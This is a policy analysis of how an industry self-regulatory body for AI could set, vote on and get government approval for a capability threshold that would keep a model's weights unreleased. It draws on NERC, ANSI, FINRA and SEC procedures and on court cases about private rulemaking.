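The rule for combining criteria can matter more than any single cut-off. Gupta and colleagues counted a result as uplift only if it met all their criteria. One criterion was that experts rate at least 10% of the model's assistance as expert-level, and all four weapon types met it, with 19% to 69%. The main criterion, which was harder to meet, required a statistically significant improvement that covered at least a tenth of the grading scale and appeared in both new and revised plans. With all the criteria required, the researchers found uplift for one weapon type, but they would have found it for all four if meeting any one criterion had been enough.

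A majority vote also makes little sense when the tests cover different steps of an attack. A model might be useless at four steps but provide the help a team lacks at the fifth. The body should combine votes only among tests of the same ability, and treat a strong result at a known bottleneck as enough to start the second round.

Experts can take such things into account, and only people can estimate what a score means for the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if fivefold uplift were found in the future. Their forecasts converged once they saw the laboratory results and each other's answers. But people can converge on a wrong answer. For that same trial, forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI, nearly twice the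 actual rate, and 27% with it, about five times the actual rate. A panel is also slower than a score, its decisions are harder for a developer to predict, and confident companies may sway it.

The most workable arrangement is probably to put an automatic hold on the weights when a result is above the action line, then give a panel a fixed time to confirm or lift it. The panel would give written reasons based on the second round. It could also impose a hold on a low-scoring model if too little effort seemed to have gone into elicitation. If the panel missed its deadline, the hold would continue. OpenAI's proposal for CAISI has the opposite default, which might be tolerable for a hosted model but not for one that the developer can never withdraw.

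### Who should run each step

| | Strength | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best and can test it during development | Gains from a low score |
| SRO staff | Can apply one method to every member | Members pay their salaries |
| Outside evaluator | Has no product to release, and often has specialist skills | May depend on developers for access and fees |
| CAISI | Can draw on government secrets and answers to the public | Has to compete with companies for scarce experts, and is open to political pressure |

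The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before 2008. It adds that companies currently give evaluators access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under confidentiality agreements. An evaluator who finds too many problems could lose access to the next model. The body's rules would therefore have to guarantee access, and the body, not the developer, should choose the evaluator. Holding unreleased models from every developer would also make a central body a prime target for spies. Testers could reduce that risk by working on the developer's machines.

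An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes that different bodies set the thresholds, test the models and block releases. CAISI would define the capability thresholds that bring a model under the rules and set a minimum standard for evaluation. Private bodies that specialise in biology, hacking or other risks would develop the tests and run them. A federal agency would make any decision that blocks a release, or at least review it promptly. Competing evaluators could improve the tests, but developers would look for the most lenient one, so the essay recommends a common minimum standard.

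For a weights threshold, the developer should do the first round of elicitation, because it has the tools and can start early. An outside evaluator should then get a similar amount of time to beat the developer's score, and the higher score should count. This removes most of the developer's incentive to test half-heartedly. SRO staff or CAISI should keep the questions and do the scoring, so that the people doing the elicitation never see the answers.

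### The developer's challenge

A developer can lose a great deal from a false alarm, so it needs a way to object. According to Thomas, a firm can appeal a FINRA decision first within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The Cato Institute essay proposes that Congress set deadlines for the agency's review and decide whether a model may be released under interim safeguards during an appeal. Interim release would suit a hosted model, but safeguards can't be enforced on weights that people have downloaded. The weights would therefore have to stay private until the appeal ended, although the developer could sell hosted access in the meantime.

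Courts might not let an industry body impose even a hold on a model's release alone. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA likely could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. A hold on one model is milder than expulsion, but the difference might be small for a company whose whole business is open weights. Review by the supervisor would protect both the developer and the rule, but it has to be quick because a model that spends six months under appeal may be obsolete when it is released.

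A developer's objection to a test result is most useful when it identifies a specific flaw, such as errors in the answer key, a model that had memorized part of the test, or testers who used help no real attacker could get. Because the questions are confidential, an expert the developer trusts could examine them under a duty of confidence. Objections to where the threshold is set belong in the drafting process, where everyone affected can respond.

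The body also has to limit retests. If the action line were 50%, a developer that submitted five slightly different versions of a model with a true rate of 53% would have about a two in three chance that at least one would pass. If the line were 44.2% and the true rate exactly 50%, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one of the five would pass. A retest should therefore use new questions, and the body should pool its results with the earlier ones unless the developer can show that the model has really changed.

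## Who votes on a threshold

After drafters propose a cut-off score and an action line, someone has to adopt them. NERC puts its standards to a vote of power companies and other interested parties. ANSI's rules call for a committee that no single interest group dominates. FINRA leaves the decision to a board with more public governors than industry ones. The choice of who votes matters more for a weights threshold than for most technical rules, because some likely voters compete with the developers that the threshold would stop from releasing weights.

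### NERC's weighted ballot

NERC sorts its voters into ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large and small electricity users, and government bodies. A company and its affiliates get one vote in each segment they qualify for. At least 75% of the voters in a standard's pool must respond, and an abstention counts as a response. The standard then needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass.

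The weighting prevents a large segment from winning by numbers alone. A segment with ten or more voters has a weight of 1, whether 12 companies vote or 200. In a smaller segment each voter adds 0.1, so a segment with four voters has a weight of 0.4. NERC multiplies each segment's weight by the share of its votes in favour, adds up the results and divides by the total weight:

approval = Σ wᵢ × yᵢ/(yᵢ + nᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ

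Here yᵢ and nᵢ are the numbers of "yes" and "no" votes in segment i, and the weight wᵢ is (yᵢ + nᵢ)/10, capped at 1. The count excludes abstentions and "no" votes without comments.

NERC's 2025 white paper describes the last step differently. In that version, NERC divides by the number of segments voting, so a segment with four voters adds at most 0.4 to the top of the fraction but a full 1 to the bottom. The Standard Processes Manual has a footnote, which the white paper omits, that reduces a small segment's weight in the total as well. NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) confirms this reading, dividing 6.816 by a total weight of 8.2 and not by the ten segments that voted. (The document gives the answer as 83.1%, 80.2% and 82.2% in different places. The first is right.)

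NERC's ballot results show that it divides by total weight rather than by the number of segments that voted. A results file that begins with NERC's *CIP-014-3 Ballot Result Summary* lists 227 "yes" votes and 30 "no" votes for FAC-003-5, a draft on keeping trees away from power lines. NERC divided the "yes" weight of 5.725 by the total weight of 6.3 and recorded 90.87%. Dividing by the nine segments that voted would have given 64%, and the draft would have failed despite support from nearly nine in ten voters.

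### The formula applied to an AI threshold

Suppose an AI industry body with five segments and 37 voters used this formula to vote on a threshold for withholding model weights. The votes are invented.

| Segment | Yes–no | Weight | Weighted "yes" vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight developers | 6–0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Open-weight developers | 0–4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cloud hosts | 3–2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Evaluators | 9–3 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
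| Public-interest groups | 8–2 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Total | 26–11 | 3.5 | 2.45 |

Under NERC's formula, the threshold gets 2.45/3.5, or 70%, and passes. All four open-weight developers, the voters whose products it would keep off the market, voted against it. Dividing by the number of segments instead would give 2.45/5, or 49%, and the threshold would fail.

The second method protects the open-weight developers here, but only because it makes almost anything hard to pass. If all 37 voters were in favour, the result would be 3.5/5, again 70%. Two "no" votes from the cloud hosts would then be enough to defeat the threshold. An AI body that copied the white paper's formula could unintentionally adopt something close to a unanimity rule.

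NERC's actual formula has a different weakness in a field this small. In a segment with ten voters or fewer, each vote counts for 0.1, so the result comes close to a simple headcount. Here the headcount is 26 out of 37, which is also 70%. Segments are meant to give minorities more influence than a headcount would, but they can't do that when most of them have fewer than ten voters. If every segment had a full weight of 1 regardless of size, the threshold would get 63% and fail.

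The result also depends on how many open-weight developers are allowed to vote. With one more voting "no", the threshold would still pass with 68%, but with two more it would get 66.2% and fall just short of two-thirds. A membership rule that left out two small companies could therefore decide the result.

A large company could also vote more than once by qualifying in several segments. Google and OpenAI have both published the weights of smaller models, and Google is also a cloud host. If two of the closed-weight developers also qualified as open-weight developers and as cloud hosts, and voted "yes" each time, support would rise to 73%. The open-weight segment's vote would become 2–4, so its objection would no longer look unanimous.

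The opponents might do better by not voting. If 10 of the 11 stayed away, only 27 of the 37 voters would respond, or 73%, short of the 75% quorum. NERC's rule works in a pool of several hundred companies, where a boycott is hard to organise. In an AI body, four developers and a few allies could easily organise one, so the body would need either a lower quorum or a rule that members must vote.

### Signs of strain at NERC

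The number of voters registered for NERC's ballots fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and only a small share of eligible companies have registered. Four of the ten voting segments have never reached their full weight. The two segments for electricity users are always short of voters, although those users pay for the grid and suffer when it fails.

Electricity users had less than 2% of the vote in the ballot on CIP-014-3, a draft about the physical security of substations. The segment for large users had one member, which didn't respond. The segment for small users had three members, and only one cast a vote that counted, which gave electricity users a weight of 0.1 out of a total of 6.4. That one voter still had about seven times as much influence as any single transmission owner, because 74 transmission owners shared a weight of 1.

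Public-interest groups in an AI body could easily end up in the same position, because they have small staffs and reading a technical annex on virology tests takes time and expertise. If only two of the ten groups in the invented ballot had voted, their segment's share of the total weight would have fallen from 29% to 7%, and the combined share of the developers and cloud hosts would have risen from 43% to 56%.

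NERC's task force also found that some voters reject a draft because they haven't read it, not because they oppose it. Some organisations have told NERC they can't keep up with the number of drafts. Requiring a comment with each "no" vote ought to discourage voters from rejecting drafts unread, but they can endorse someone else's comments instead of writing their own. In the CIP-014-3 ballot, the voters behind 37 of the 108 "no" votes that counted did this. Many of them may have read the draft and agreed with the objection they endorsed, but the record doesn't show which ones had.

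Letting one company vote in several segments also causes problems. Duke Energy cast four "no" votes on CIP-014-3. Black Hills Corporation, another utility, voted for it in three segments and against it in a fourth. The task force found that a company's votes may not match its management's position. Some respondents to its survey complained that large utilities that own generation, transmission and distribution can dominate a ballot.

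In 2024, NERC's board used a special power that it had not used for more than ten years. It used the power twice, once to finish the cold-weather standard and once for a standard on how solar, wind and battery plants ride through disturbances. Even so, many survey respondents wanted to keep the two-thirds requirement and voting by segment. Curry explains in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* that NERC's planned replacement would cut the pool to about 24 members.

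### ANSI's balance rule

ANSI deals with the problem before the vote by limiting who sits on the committee. Its Essential Requirements forbid any single interest category, individual or organisation to dominate the process. The usual test is that no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. The standards developer defines the categories, often producers, users and people with a general interest. It must seek participants from each, though it can't force anyone to take part.

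The 37 voters in the invented ballot would meet the one-third limit if each of the five segments counted as a separate category. The largest segment, the evaluators, has 12 voters, or 32%. But the developers and cloud hosts could reasonably count as one category, producers, with 15 voters, or 41%. To meet the limit, the body would then have to add at least eight voters from outside the industry or take votes away from some of the companies.

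Balancing producers against everyone else would still not protect open-weight developers, because they would share a category with their closed-weight rivals. A body that borrowed ANSI's rule for a weights threshold should put the two groups in separate categories. It should also give organisations that use open weights, such as universities and small software companies, their own category. Their interests differ from those of a public-interest group worried about pathogens, and a single "general interest" category would hide the difference.

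### FINRA's board

FINRA's board approves its ordinary rules and sends them to the SEC. Member firms don't vote on these rules, but they elect some of the board's governors. In the summer of 2026, they elected one governor to represent small firms and one to represent large firms (FINRA, 2026). By Thomas's count, the board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, along with the chief executive.

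If all 23 governors vote and a simple majority decides, the 12 public governors can adopt a rule without any industry votes. To adopt one, the industry governors need the votes of two public governors, or of one public governor and the chief executive. Under the same arrangement for an AI threshold, neither group of developers could impose or block a result without persuading at least one governor who has no product to sell.

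FINRA now wants to give up its public-majority rules. On 2 November 2026, it asked the SEC to approve a smaller board of 13 to 20 members, on which industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that industry could also have a majority on the nominating and regulatory policy committees. On a 13-member board with seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive, the industry governors could adopt a rule by themselves.

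The public majority goes back to a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly. Nasdaq's market makers, the firms that quote prices and trade with investors, had exercised undue influence over NASD, their regulator. NASD had to accept 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation in its governance.

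FINRA argues that the original conflict disappeared when NASD sold its stake in Nasdaq in 2006. It also cites the professional staff who decide on enforcement, its independent hearings and SEC oversight, and expects the new board to make better use of industry expertise. These arguments are reasonable for a body that no longer owns a market, but they don't apply to an AI body, whose industry governors would come from companies that sell hosted models that compete with open ones.

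### Thomas's design

Thomas would keep the public majority, with independent governors outnumbering industry governors by two or three. No independent governor could have a material business relationship with a member. Governors would approve rules but not draft them, so they would need judgement and some fluency in AI but not a research record. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

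The member developers would elect the industry governors, though founding members might each have a seat at first. Thomas prefers elections because a company with a guaranteed seat can push for rules that suit it alone. Elections address that problem but protect less well against a majority with a common interest. If six closed-weight and four open-weight developers filled five seats by majority vote, the six could win all five. FINRA avoids a similar problem by reserving seats for firms of different sizes. An AI body could reserve at least one seat for open-weight developers, or allocate seats in proportion to votes.

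A new independent governor would need approval from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. Thomas wants both sides to respect the people who hold the balance of power. But if closed-weight developers held most of the industry seats, they could reject any candidate who had publicly supported open weights, and over several terms the independent majority might come to share their view. Reserved seats would not prevent this, because a single open-weight governor would still be outvoted within the industry group. Perhaps only the first candidate for a vacancy should need approval from both groups, and if the industry governors refuse, the independents should choose alone.

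Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no votes or board seats. Thomas points out that their staff can't get the security clearances that sensitive tests require, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American AI rules. He also notes that foreign companies already list their shares on US exchanges under rules they had no part in writing. These points seem right, but Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish many of the leading open models, so leaving them out removes a large part of the open-weight side from the electorate. The few American open-weight companies left would vote on behalf of a much larger community of users, with a weight of 0.1 each.

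The supervisor would decide which companies qualify for membership. Thomas wants the criteria to capture new companies so that their interests are represented. The supervisor could also designate individual companies that had arranged their affairs to escape the rules. The incumbents shouldn't hold this power, because two more open-weight developers would have reversed the result of the invented ballot. A government agency could misuse the power too, for example by admitting a friendly company just before a vote. Fixing the list of voters when drafting begins would limit such misuse, though NERC's voters complain that a similar cut-off shuts out people who become interested later.

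Thomas also puts the supervisor in charge of the rules for open-weight models. He is thinking mainly of foreign models, and doesn't say who would decide when an American member must withhold its own weights. If the supervisor decided that too, the members might never vote on a weights threshold, which would largely remove the problem of rivals voting on each other's products. But a political appointee would then control the threshold. Since the president can't dismiss the board, it would be odd to take away from it one of the few safety decisions that nobody can reverse.

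As a compromise, the board could adopt the threshold by a majority vote of its independent governors. Industry governors could speak but not vote. The threshold would still need the supervisor's approval.

### Rivals voting on open releases

The US Supreme Court dealt with a vote among competitors in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside a building. Indian Head made plastic conduit, which was cheaper to install, and proposed that the code allow it too. One of the association's expert panels agreed.

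The proposal then went to the association's annual meeting. Steel companies spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, signed up 155 of them, including sales agents and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

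The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, and the worry that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire had a scientific basis. A jury nevertheless found that Allied Tube had unreasonably restrained trade, and awarded damages of $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied Tube replied that it had only tried to influence a code that governments adopt, and that the law protects lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected that defence by seven votes to two. The association was a private body whose members had an economic interest in restraining competition. Indian Head had also lost sales because its product lacked the association's approval, apart from any sales it lost because governments adopted the code.

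A weights threshold could produce a very similar dispute. Like the steel companies, closed-weight developers would face a cheaper rival product and have a genuine safety argument against it. Their votes decide the outcome of the invented ballot. Without them, the same formula gives 1.85/2.9, or 64%, and the threshold fails, as an open-weight developer's lawyers would quickly work out.

The decision doesn't forbid competitors to vote on standards. The Court recognised that private standards can help competition when the procedure keeps members with a stake in the outcome from biasing the process. The steel companies were at fault because they packed the meeting with people who shared their interest. A body with a fixed membership and one vote for each company would be harder to pack, though a company that voted in three segments through its affiliates would bring back some of the problem.

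There are good reasons to let closed-weight developers vote. They have usually built the most capable models first, so they know what those models can do and which tests fail to detect it. The threshold would also bind them, and some publish open models. They would be affected if somebody used an open model in a biological attack, because Congress might well respond with rules for the whole industry. Excluding only closed-weight developers would also leave open-weight developers voting on a rule they have a strong commercial reason to defeat.

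A company can share what it knows without having a vote, by submitting test results, answering the drafters' questions and commenting in public. Its vote mainly adds its preference, which is hard to separate from its interest in revenue. A closed-weight developer could support a low threshold in good faith and still gain customers from it. The rule would also have little effect on that developer if it had no plan to publish weights.

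The best solution is probably to exclude both groups of developers from the vote on the cut-off score. In the invented ballot, that leaves the cloud hosts, evaluators and public-interest groups, who support the threshold by 1.85/2.5, or 74%, a larger majority than before. The body could then show a court that no competitor's vote had decided the result. Some cloud hosts also develop models, so they might have to be excluded too, which would raise the figure to 77.5%. The remaining voters also have interests. Evaluators get more work from a rule that requires more testing, and a public-interest group may depend on a donor with money in an AI company. But their gains don't come from keeping one particular product off the market.

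Developers could still vote on matters that affect them all alike, such as the description of the harm or the rules for handling confidential questions. The body would have to hold a separate vote on these matters, because a single vote on the whole package would let developers indirectly influence the cut-off.

Thomas wants Congress to pass an antitrust exception, and he sees an interim one in the Defense Production Act. Either would let companies discuss a threshold without fear of triple damages. Either could also prevent an open-weight developer from suing as Indian Head did, leaving it only the body's own procedure and appeals. A broader exception would therefore strengthen the case for keeping rivals out of the vote.

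The Standards Authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning has more reason to worry about antitrust law because it would have no government oversight. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that President Trump told reporters in September that the companies are "going to be policing each other". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe a framework that Trump has endorsed but that operates outside formal government monitoring. A president's encouragement doesn't by itself exempt anyone from antitrust law. If the three companies announced a threshold for open weights, and cloud hosts then refused to carry a rival's model for exceeding it, the rival could argue that it was in Indian Head's position. The authority would face much less legal risk if it published test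 methods and let each company decide what to release, but then it would not really have a threshold.

### Capture by the industry

Capture usually means an industry gets a regulator to go easy on it, as Nasdaq's market makers did. A weights threshold could similarly be set so high that no model ever reaches it. It could also be too strict, if most members wanted to burden a minority. A board has to guard against both, and some defences against lax rules make overly strict ones more likely.

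Thomas argues that members will want enforcement because they want their rivals scrutinised. For most rules that is an advantage. But a rule on open weights would rarely restrict closed-weight developers, who would be eager to see it enforced against others, so the same rivalry could make the body unfair.

Thomas proposes other defences that don't depend on rivalry. The SRO would have a legal duty to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish it for neglect or enforce them directly. A charge on providers of computing power, rather than dues, would fund the SRO, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its share. This protection is limited because Google and Amazon are among the largest providers of computing power and also develop models. They would pass the cost on to customers, but the SRO's budget would still depend partly on their sales. If a statute fixed the charge within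 the upper and lower limits he proposes, they would have little room to bargain over it.

The drafting stage is harder to protect. Thomas would have member companies lend experts to the technical committees that write the rules, to keep the body's knowledge current. An independent governor who isn't a virologist will struggle to tell whether the drafters chose a 50% cut-off for scientific reasons or because of a product planned for the spring. The committees should therefore record who proposed each number and who employs them, and the board should get at least one alternative cut-off, with an estimate of which models each cut-off would stop.

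Some critics, including Steele, think even a well-designed board should not replace public oversight. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions in private, without political accountability. She cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and she wants any new structure to be representative, transparent and accountable. Independent governors would only partly meet these demands, because voters can't remove them and, in Thomas's design, the industry would help choose them.

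Defenders of the SRO reply that the alternatives are weak in other ways. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, writes in the abstract of a paper that the government lacks the capacity to detect the risks of advanced models or to judge the laboratories' safeguards (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency the same pay, funding and speed as an SRO, but he doubts that it would, because he estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year. Gadinis is more worried about the White House and wants standard-setting and auditing to be independent of it.

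These replies are good arguments for using industry's knowledge and limiting the president's influence over the body, but they are less convincing as arguments for giving companies votes. An independent majority could hire the same engineers at the same salaries, hear the same evidence and set the threshold without the votes of anyone who stands to profit.

Publishing the votes would make capture easier to detect. NERC's results list every organisation by name, with its segment and how it voted, so an outsider can see that Black Hills cast conflicting votes. An AI body should likewise publish how each governor and voting organisation voted, with a short statement of their reasons and any financial interest. A university that had lost access to a model could then see whether the people who cast the deciding votes had examined the biology or sold an alternative to the model.

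## How a regulator approves, returns or rewrites a standard

A threshold adopted by an industry board binds nobody until the government approves it. Two federal laws show how that approval can work. FERC reviews NERC's standards under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, and the SEC reviews FINRA's rules under section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act. The two laws differ mainly in how long the agency may take and whether it can change the text itself.

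### FERC's power to approve or return

Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, NERC must file every new or revised standard with FERC. FERC may approve a standard that is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". The standard takes effect on approval. If FERC disapproves of any part, it must return the standard to NERC for more work, because it cannot correct the text itself.

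FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on the content of a standard, but it must not defer to NERC on the standard's effect on competition. An AI law should copy this distinction. The supervisor could then accept the industry body's view that a virology test tracks real danger, but judge for itself whether the cut-off score mainly keeps cheaper rivals off the market. The two questions overlap, because a lower cut-off also stops more open models that are harmless. The supervisor would need to see the cut-offs the body rejected and which models each would have stopped.

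FERC can also order NERC to propose a standard on "a specific matter". The law article *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* examines how far FERC can dictate a standard's content through such an order, since it can't write the standard itself. Some orders are detailed. In 2023, FERC ordered new standards on how solar, wind and battery plants connect to the grid. It told NERC to make plant owners install equipment that records disturbances, and named the computer model to use for small generators. An AI supervisor could similarly order a biological threshold that assumes a small team without a specialist and a model without its safeguards, and let the industry body choose the tests and the score.

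### The SEC's deadlines

Under Section 19, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, FINRA files a proposed rule with a short explanation, and the SEC publishes a notice and invites comments. Within 45 days of publication, the SEC must approve the rule, disapprove it or open proceedings to consider disapproval. It can extend this period by up to 45 days. Proceedings must end within 180 days of the original publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses a deadline, the law treats the rule as approved.

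The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the securities laws and disapprove one that isn't. It normally has to wait at least 30 days before approving, though some routine changes take effect on filing.

Unlike FERC, the SEC can rewrite the rules it supervises. It may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules, but only after publishing the proposed text and its reasons and hearing written and oral arguments. It must also explain how it resolved any disputed facts. Section 19 sets no deadline for this procedure, which could easily take longer than an ordinary approval.

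FERC has no deadline for deciding on a standard, but its recent decisions took between two and a half and four and a half months. For example, NERC filed five standards for solar, wind and battery plants on 4 November 2025, the last day FERC had allowed, and FERC's approval appeared in the Federal Register (2026) 112 days later.

The table compares these times with the lag of 4 to 7 months before open models match closed ones at hacking. The last two columns show how many days the body would have for scoping, drafting and voting if it started work on the day the first closed model crossed the threshold.

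| Review | Days | Left from a 4-month lag | Left from a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC, NERC's revised rulebook (2023) | 74 | 48 | 139 |
| FERC, second cold-weather standard (2024) | 132 | None | 81 |
| FERC, solar, wind and battery standards (2026) | 112 | 10 | 101 |
| SEC, first deadline | 45 | 77 | 168 |
| SEC, first deadline with extension | 90 | 32 | 123 |
| SEC, longest permitted review | 240 | None | None |

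The FERC figures are actual times, while the SEC figures are legal limits that run from publication of the notice. Even so, government review could use up most of the time available. A body that drafted and voted on a standard in three months would still be too late if its supervisor took another four to review it.

### Why private rules need approval

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private bodies may help regulate an industry only if a government agency has authority over them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two Supreme Court cases about coal.

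In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours for the whole industry. It objected that private companies were regulating their competitors, and called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". A group of closed-weight developers that imposed a threshold on open-weight rivals would have the same problem. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised law under which boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify.

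The Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company estimates the costs of a fund that subsidises telecommunications services, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the charges carriers pay. Opponents complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company's recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

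An AI supervisor could therefore approve every threshold the industry body sent it, provided it had real power to refuse. But the Court's wording leaves some doubt about a rule that takes effect because a deadline passed, since a developer could argue that an agency's silence doesn't count as its say-so. Congress could remove that doubt by requiring a government official to sign each threshold, though this would give up the SEC law's protection against an agency that never answers.

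### The horseracing and FINRA cases

The most important recent dispute concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, first found this arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022 (FBT Gibbons, *Off to the Races*, 2026). Congress then gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules.

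That change largely settled the argument about rulemaking. The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, from December 2025, notes that all three appeals courts to consider the amended law accepted this part of it. The courts disagreed about enforcement, and they divided again when the Supreme Court told them to reconsider their decisions after *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law, and the Fifth Circuit reissued its earlier ruling against the enforcement powers in June 2026.

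The authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue without first asking the FTC. Its penalties take effect at once unless an administrative judge or the FTC suspends them. The Fifth Circuit thought FTC review at the end of this process was not enough, partly because a company under investigation might settle before the FTC saw the case. The Sixth Circuit replied that every sanction was subject to oversight and that the FTC could write a rule requiring the authority to get permission first. Because the challengers attacked the whole law, the Sixth Circuit required them to show that it could never operate validly.

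In September, both sides had petitions pending that asked the Supreme Court to take the dispute, and the federal government wants the Court to reverse the Fifth Circuit. Until the Court settles the question, an AI body's power to write rules under close supervision looks fairly secure, but its power to enforce them does not look secure.

*Alpine* also concerned enforcement. In that case, an appeals court doubted that FINRA could expel a member before the SEC reviewed the merits. An AI body could reduce the risk of a similar challenge by putting the duty to withhold weights into the standard itself. A rule that no member may publish weights until its model passes the tests would bind developers because the supervisor had approved it. The body's staff would only apply the rule, although the supervisor should still have to confirm any disputed result.

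It is less clear whether the supervisor must be able to edit the rules as well as reject them. Thomas notes that some courts have suggested it must, and Congress gave the FTC that power after a court ruled against the original law. FERC can't edit a NERC standard, but it can refuse one as contrary to the public interest. The FTC has less freedom to refuse. The *HISA Cert Petition* (2026), filed by Oklahoma and other challengers, argues that the FTC has to adopt any rule consistent with the law, even one it considers bad policy. The safest AI law would combine FERC's broad public-interest test with the SEC's power to edit.

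The Cato Institute essay describes the drawback of this caution. When Congress set up securities regulation in 1934, it expected the stock exchanges to lead and the SEC to intervene rarely. Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress required SEC approval for more of the exchanges' rules and gave it more power to change them. Closer supervision makes a private body easier to defend in court, but it adds the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Those delays would be tolerable for most AI rules, but a weights threshold could take effect after the model it was meant to cover has been released.

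### The Appointments Clause objection

The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-market litigation group, thinks an AI body modeled on FINRA would be unconstitutional however closely a regulator reviewed its work. It filed a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC* arguing that FINRA itself violates the Appointments Clause of the Constitution. The clause requires officers who exercise significant federal power to take office in particular ways, usually by presidential nomination and Senate confirmation.

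FINRA examines firms, enforces federal securities law and writes rules, but its leaders weren't appointed this way. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, concludes that "the presidency can't be privatized". In Morgan's view, SEC approval of each rule doesn't solve the problem, because FINRA's leaders still lack a valid appointment. The horseracing authority faces the same argument in a petition to the Supreme Court, *Gulf Coast Racing*. In September the docket tracker Supreme Court Report put the chance of the Court hearing the case at 28%, compared with about 4% for a typical paid petition.

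The best reply is that the clause covers people who hold a continuing position "established by law", while FINRA's governors hold positions in a private corporation. In 1995, the Court treated the railway company Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it for public purposes and the government had permanent power to choose most of its directors. FINRA's member firms and board choose its governors. If FINRA is private, the relevant test is whether it works under the SEC. Under the coal and telecommunications cases, a private body may propose rules that public officials then adopt.

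This reply works better for proposing a threshold than for enforcing one. A law could strengthen it by requiring a Senate-confirmed official to approve each threshold and decide any contested hold on a model. Morgan would presumably still object to private examiners, but their findings would no longer be binding on their own.

Thomas's design also has to keep the body private while Congress and the supervisor shape much of it. He suggests Congress could name the first independent governors, while the supervisor would approve the budget and could veto later candidates. Courts sometimes consider such controls together when deciding whether a body is part of the government. If they decided that the AI body was, the president would probably have to appoint its board and could dismiss the members. The board would then lose the independence Thomas intended. Congress should therefore be wary of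 giving the supervisor more control over the board than it needs to supervise the rules.

### A request with a deadline

Thomas expects an industry body, left alone, to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. To prevent this, he would give its supervisor a combination of FERC's and the SEC's powers. The supervisor could request a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline, and put its own rule into effect if the body's response was inadequate. Developers would rather draft the rule themselves, so the threat of an imposed rule should make them act.

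The design fixes a weakness in section 215. FERC spent years returning to cold-weather protection because it could ask for a better standard but not write one. FERC can impose consequences for an inadequate response, though Thomas says it cannot. The law lets it take "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to enforce its orders. After public notice, it can also change NERC's rules, including how NERC votes on standards. But punishing NERC doesn't produce a standard, and changing its voting system takes time.

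The threat of a threshold imposed by the supervisor may not work on every member of an AI body. An open-weight developer would probably prefer a threshold it had helped to write. A closed-weight developer might welcome a strict limit on its rivals, and could help bring one about by blocking agreement until the deadline passed. If independent governors adopt the threshold, as seems best, they should be able to answer the request without the developers' votes.

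The supervisor also has to be able to carry out its threat quickly. Suppose it accepts comments on its request for 30 days, gives the body 90 days to answer, spends 30 days judging the answer and then takes 120 days to write its own rule. That adds up to 270 days, or about nine months, which is longer than the whole lag for hacking. It could finish in 150 days if it drafted a backup during the body's 90 days and took comments on both versions while judging the answer. The supervisor would then need enough expert staff to write a threshold by itself, and Congress might ask why the industry body is needed. The body would be justified only if it usually produced the better draft.

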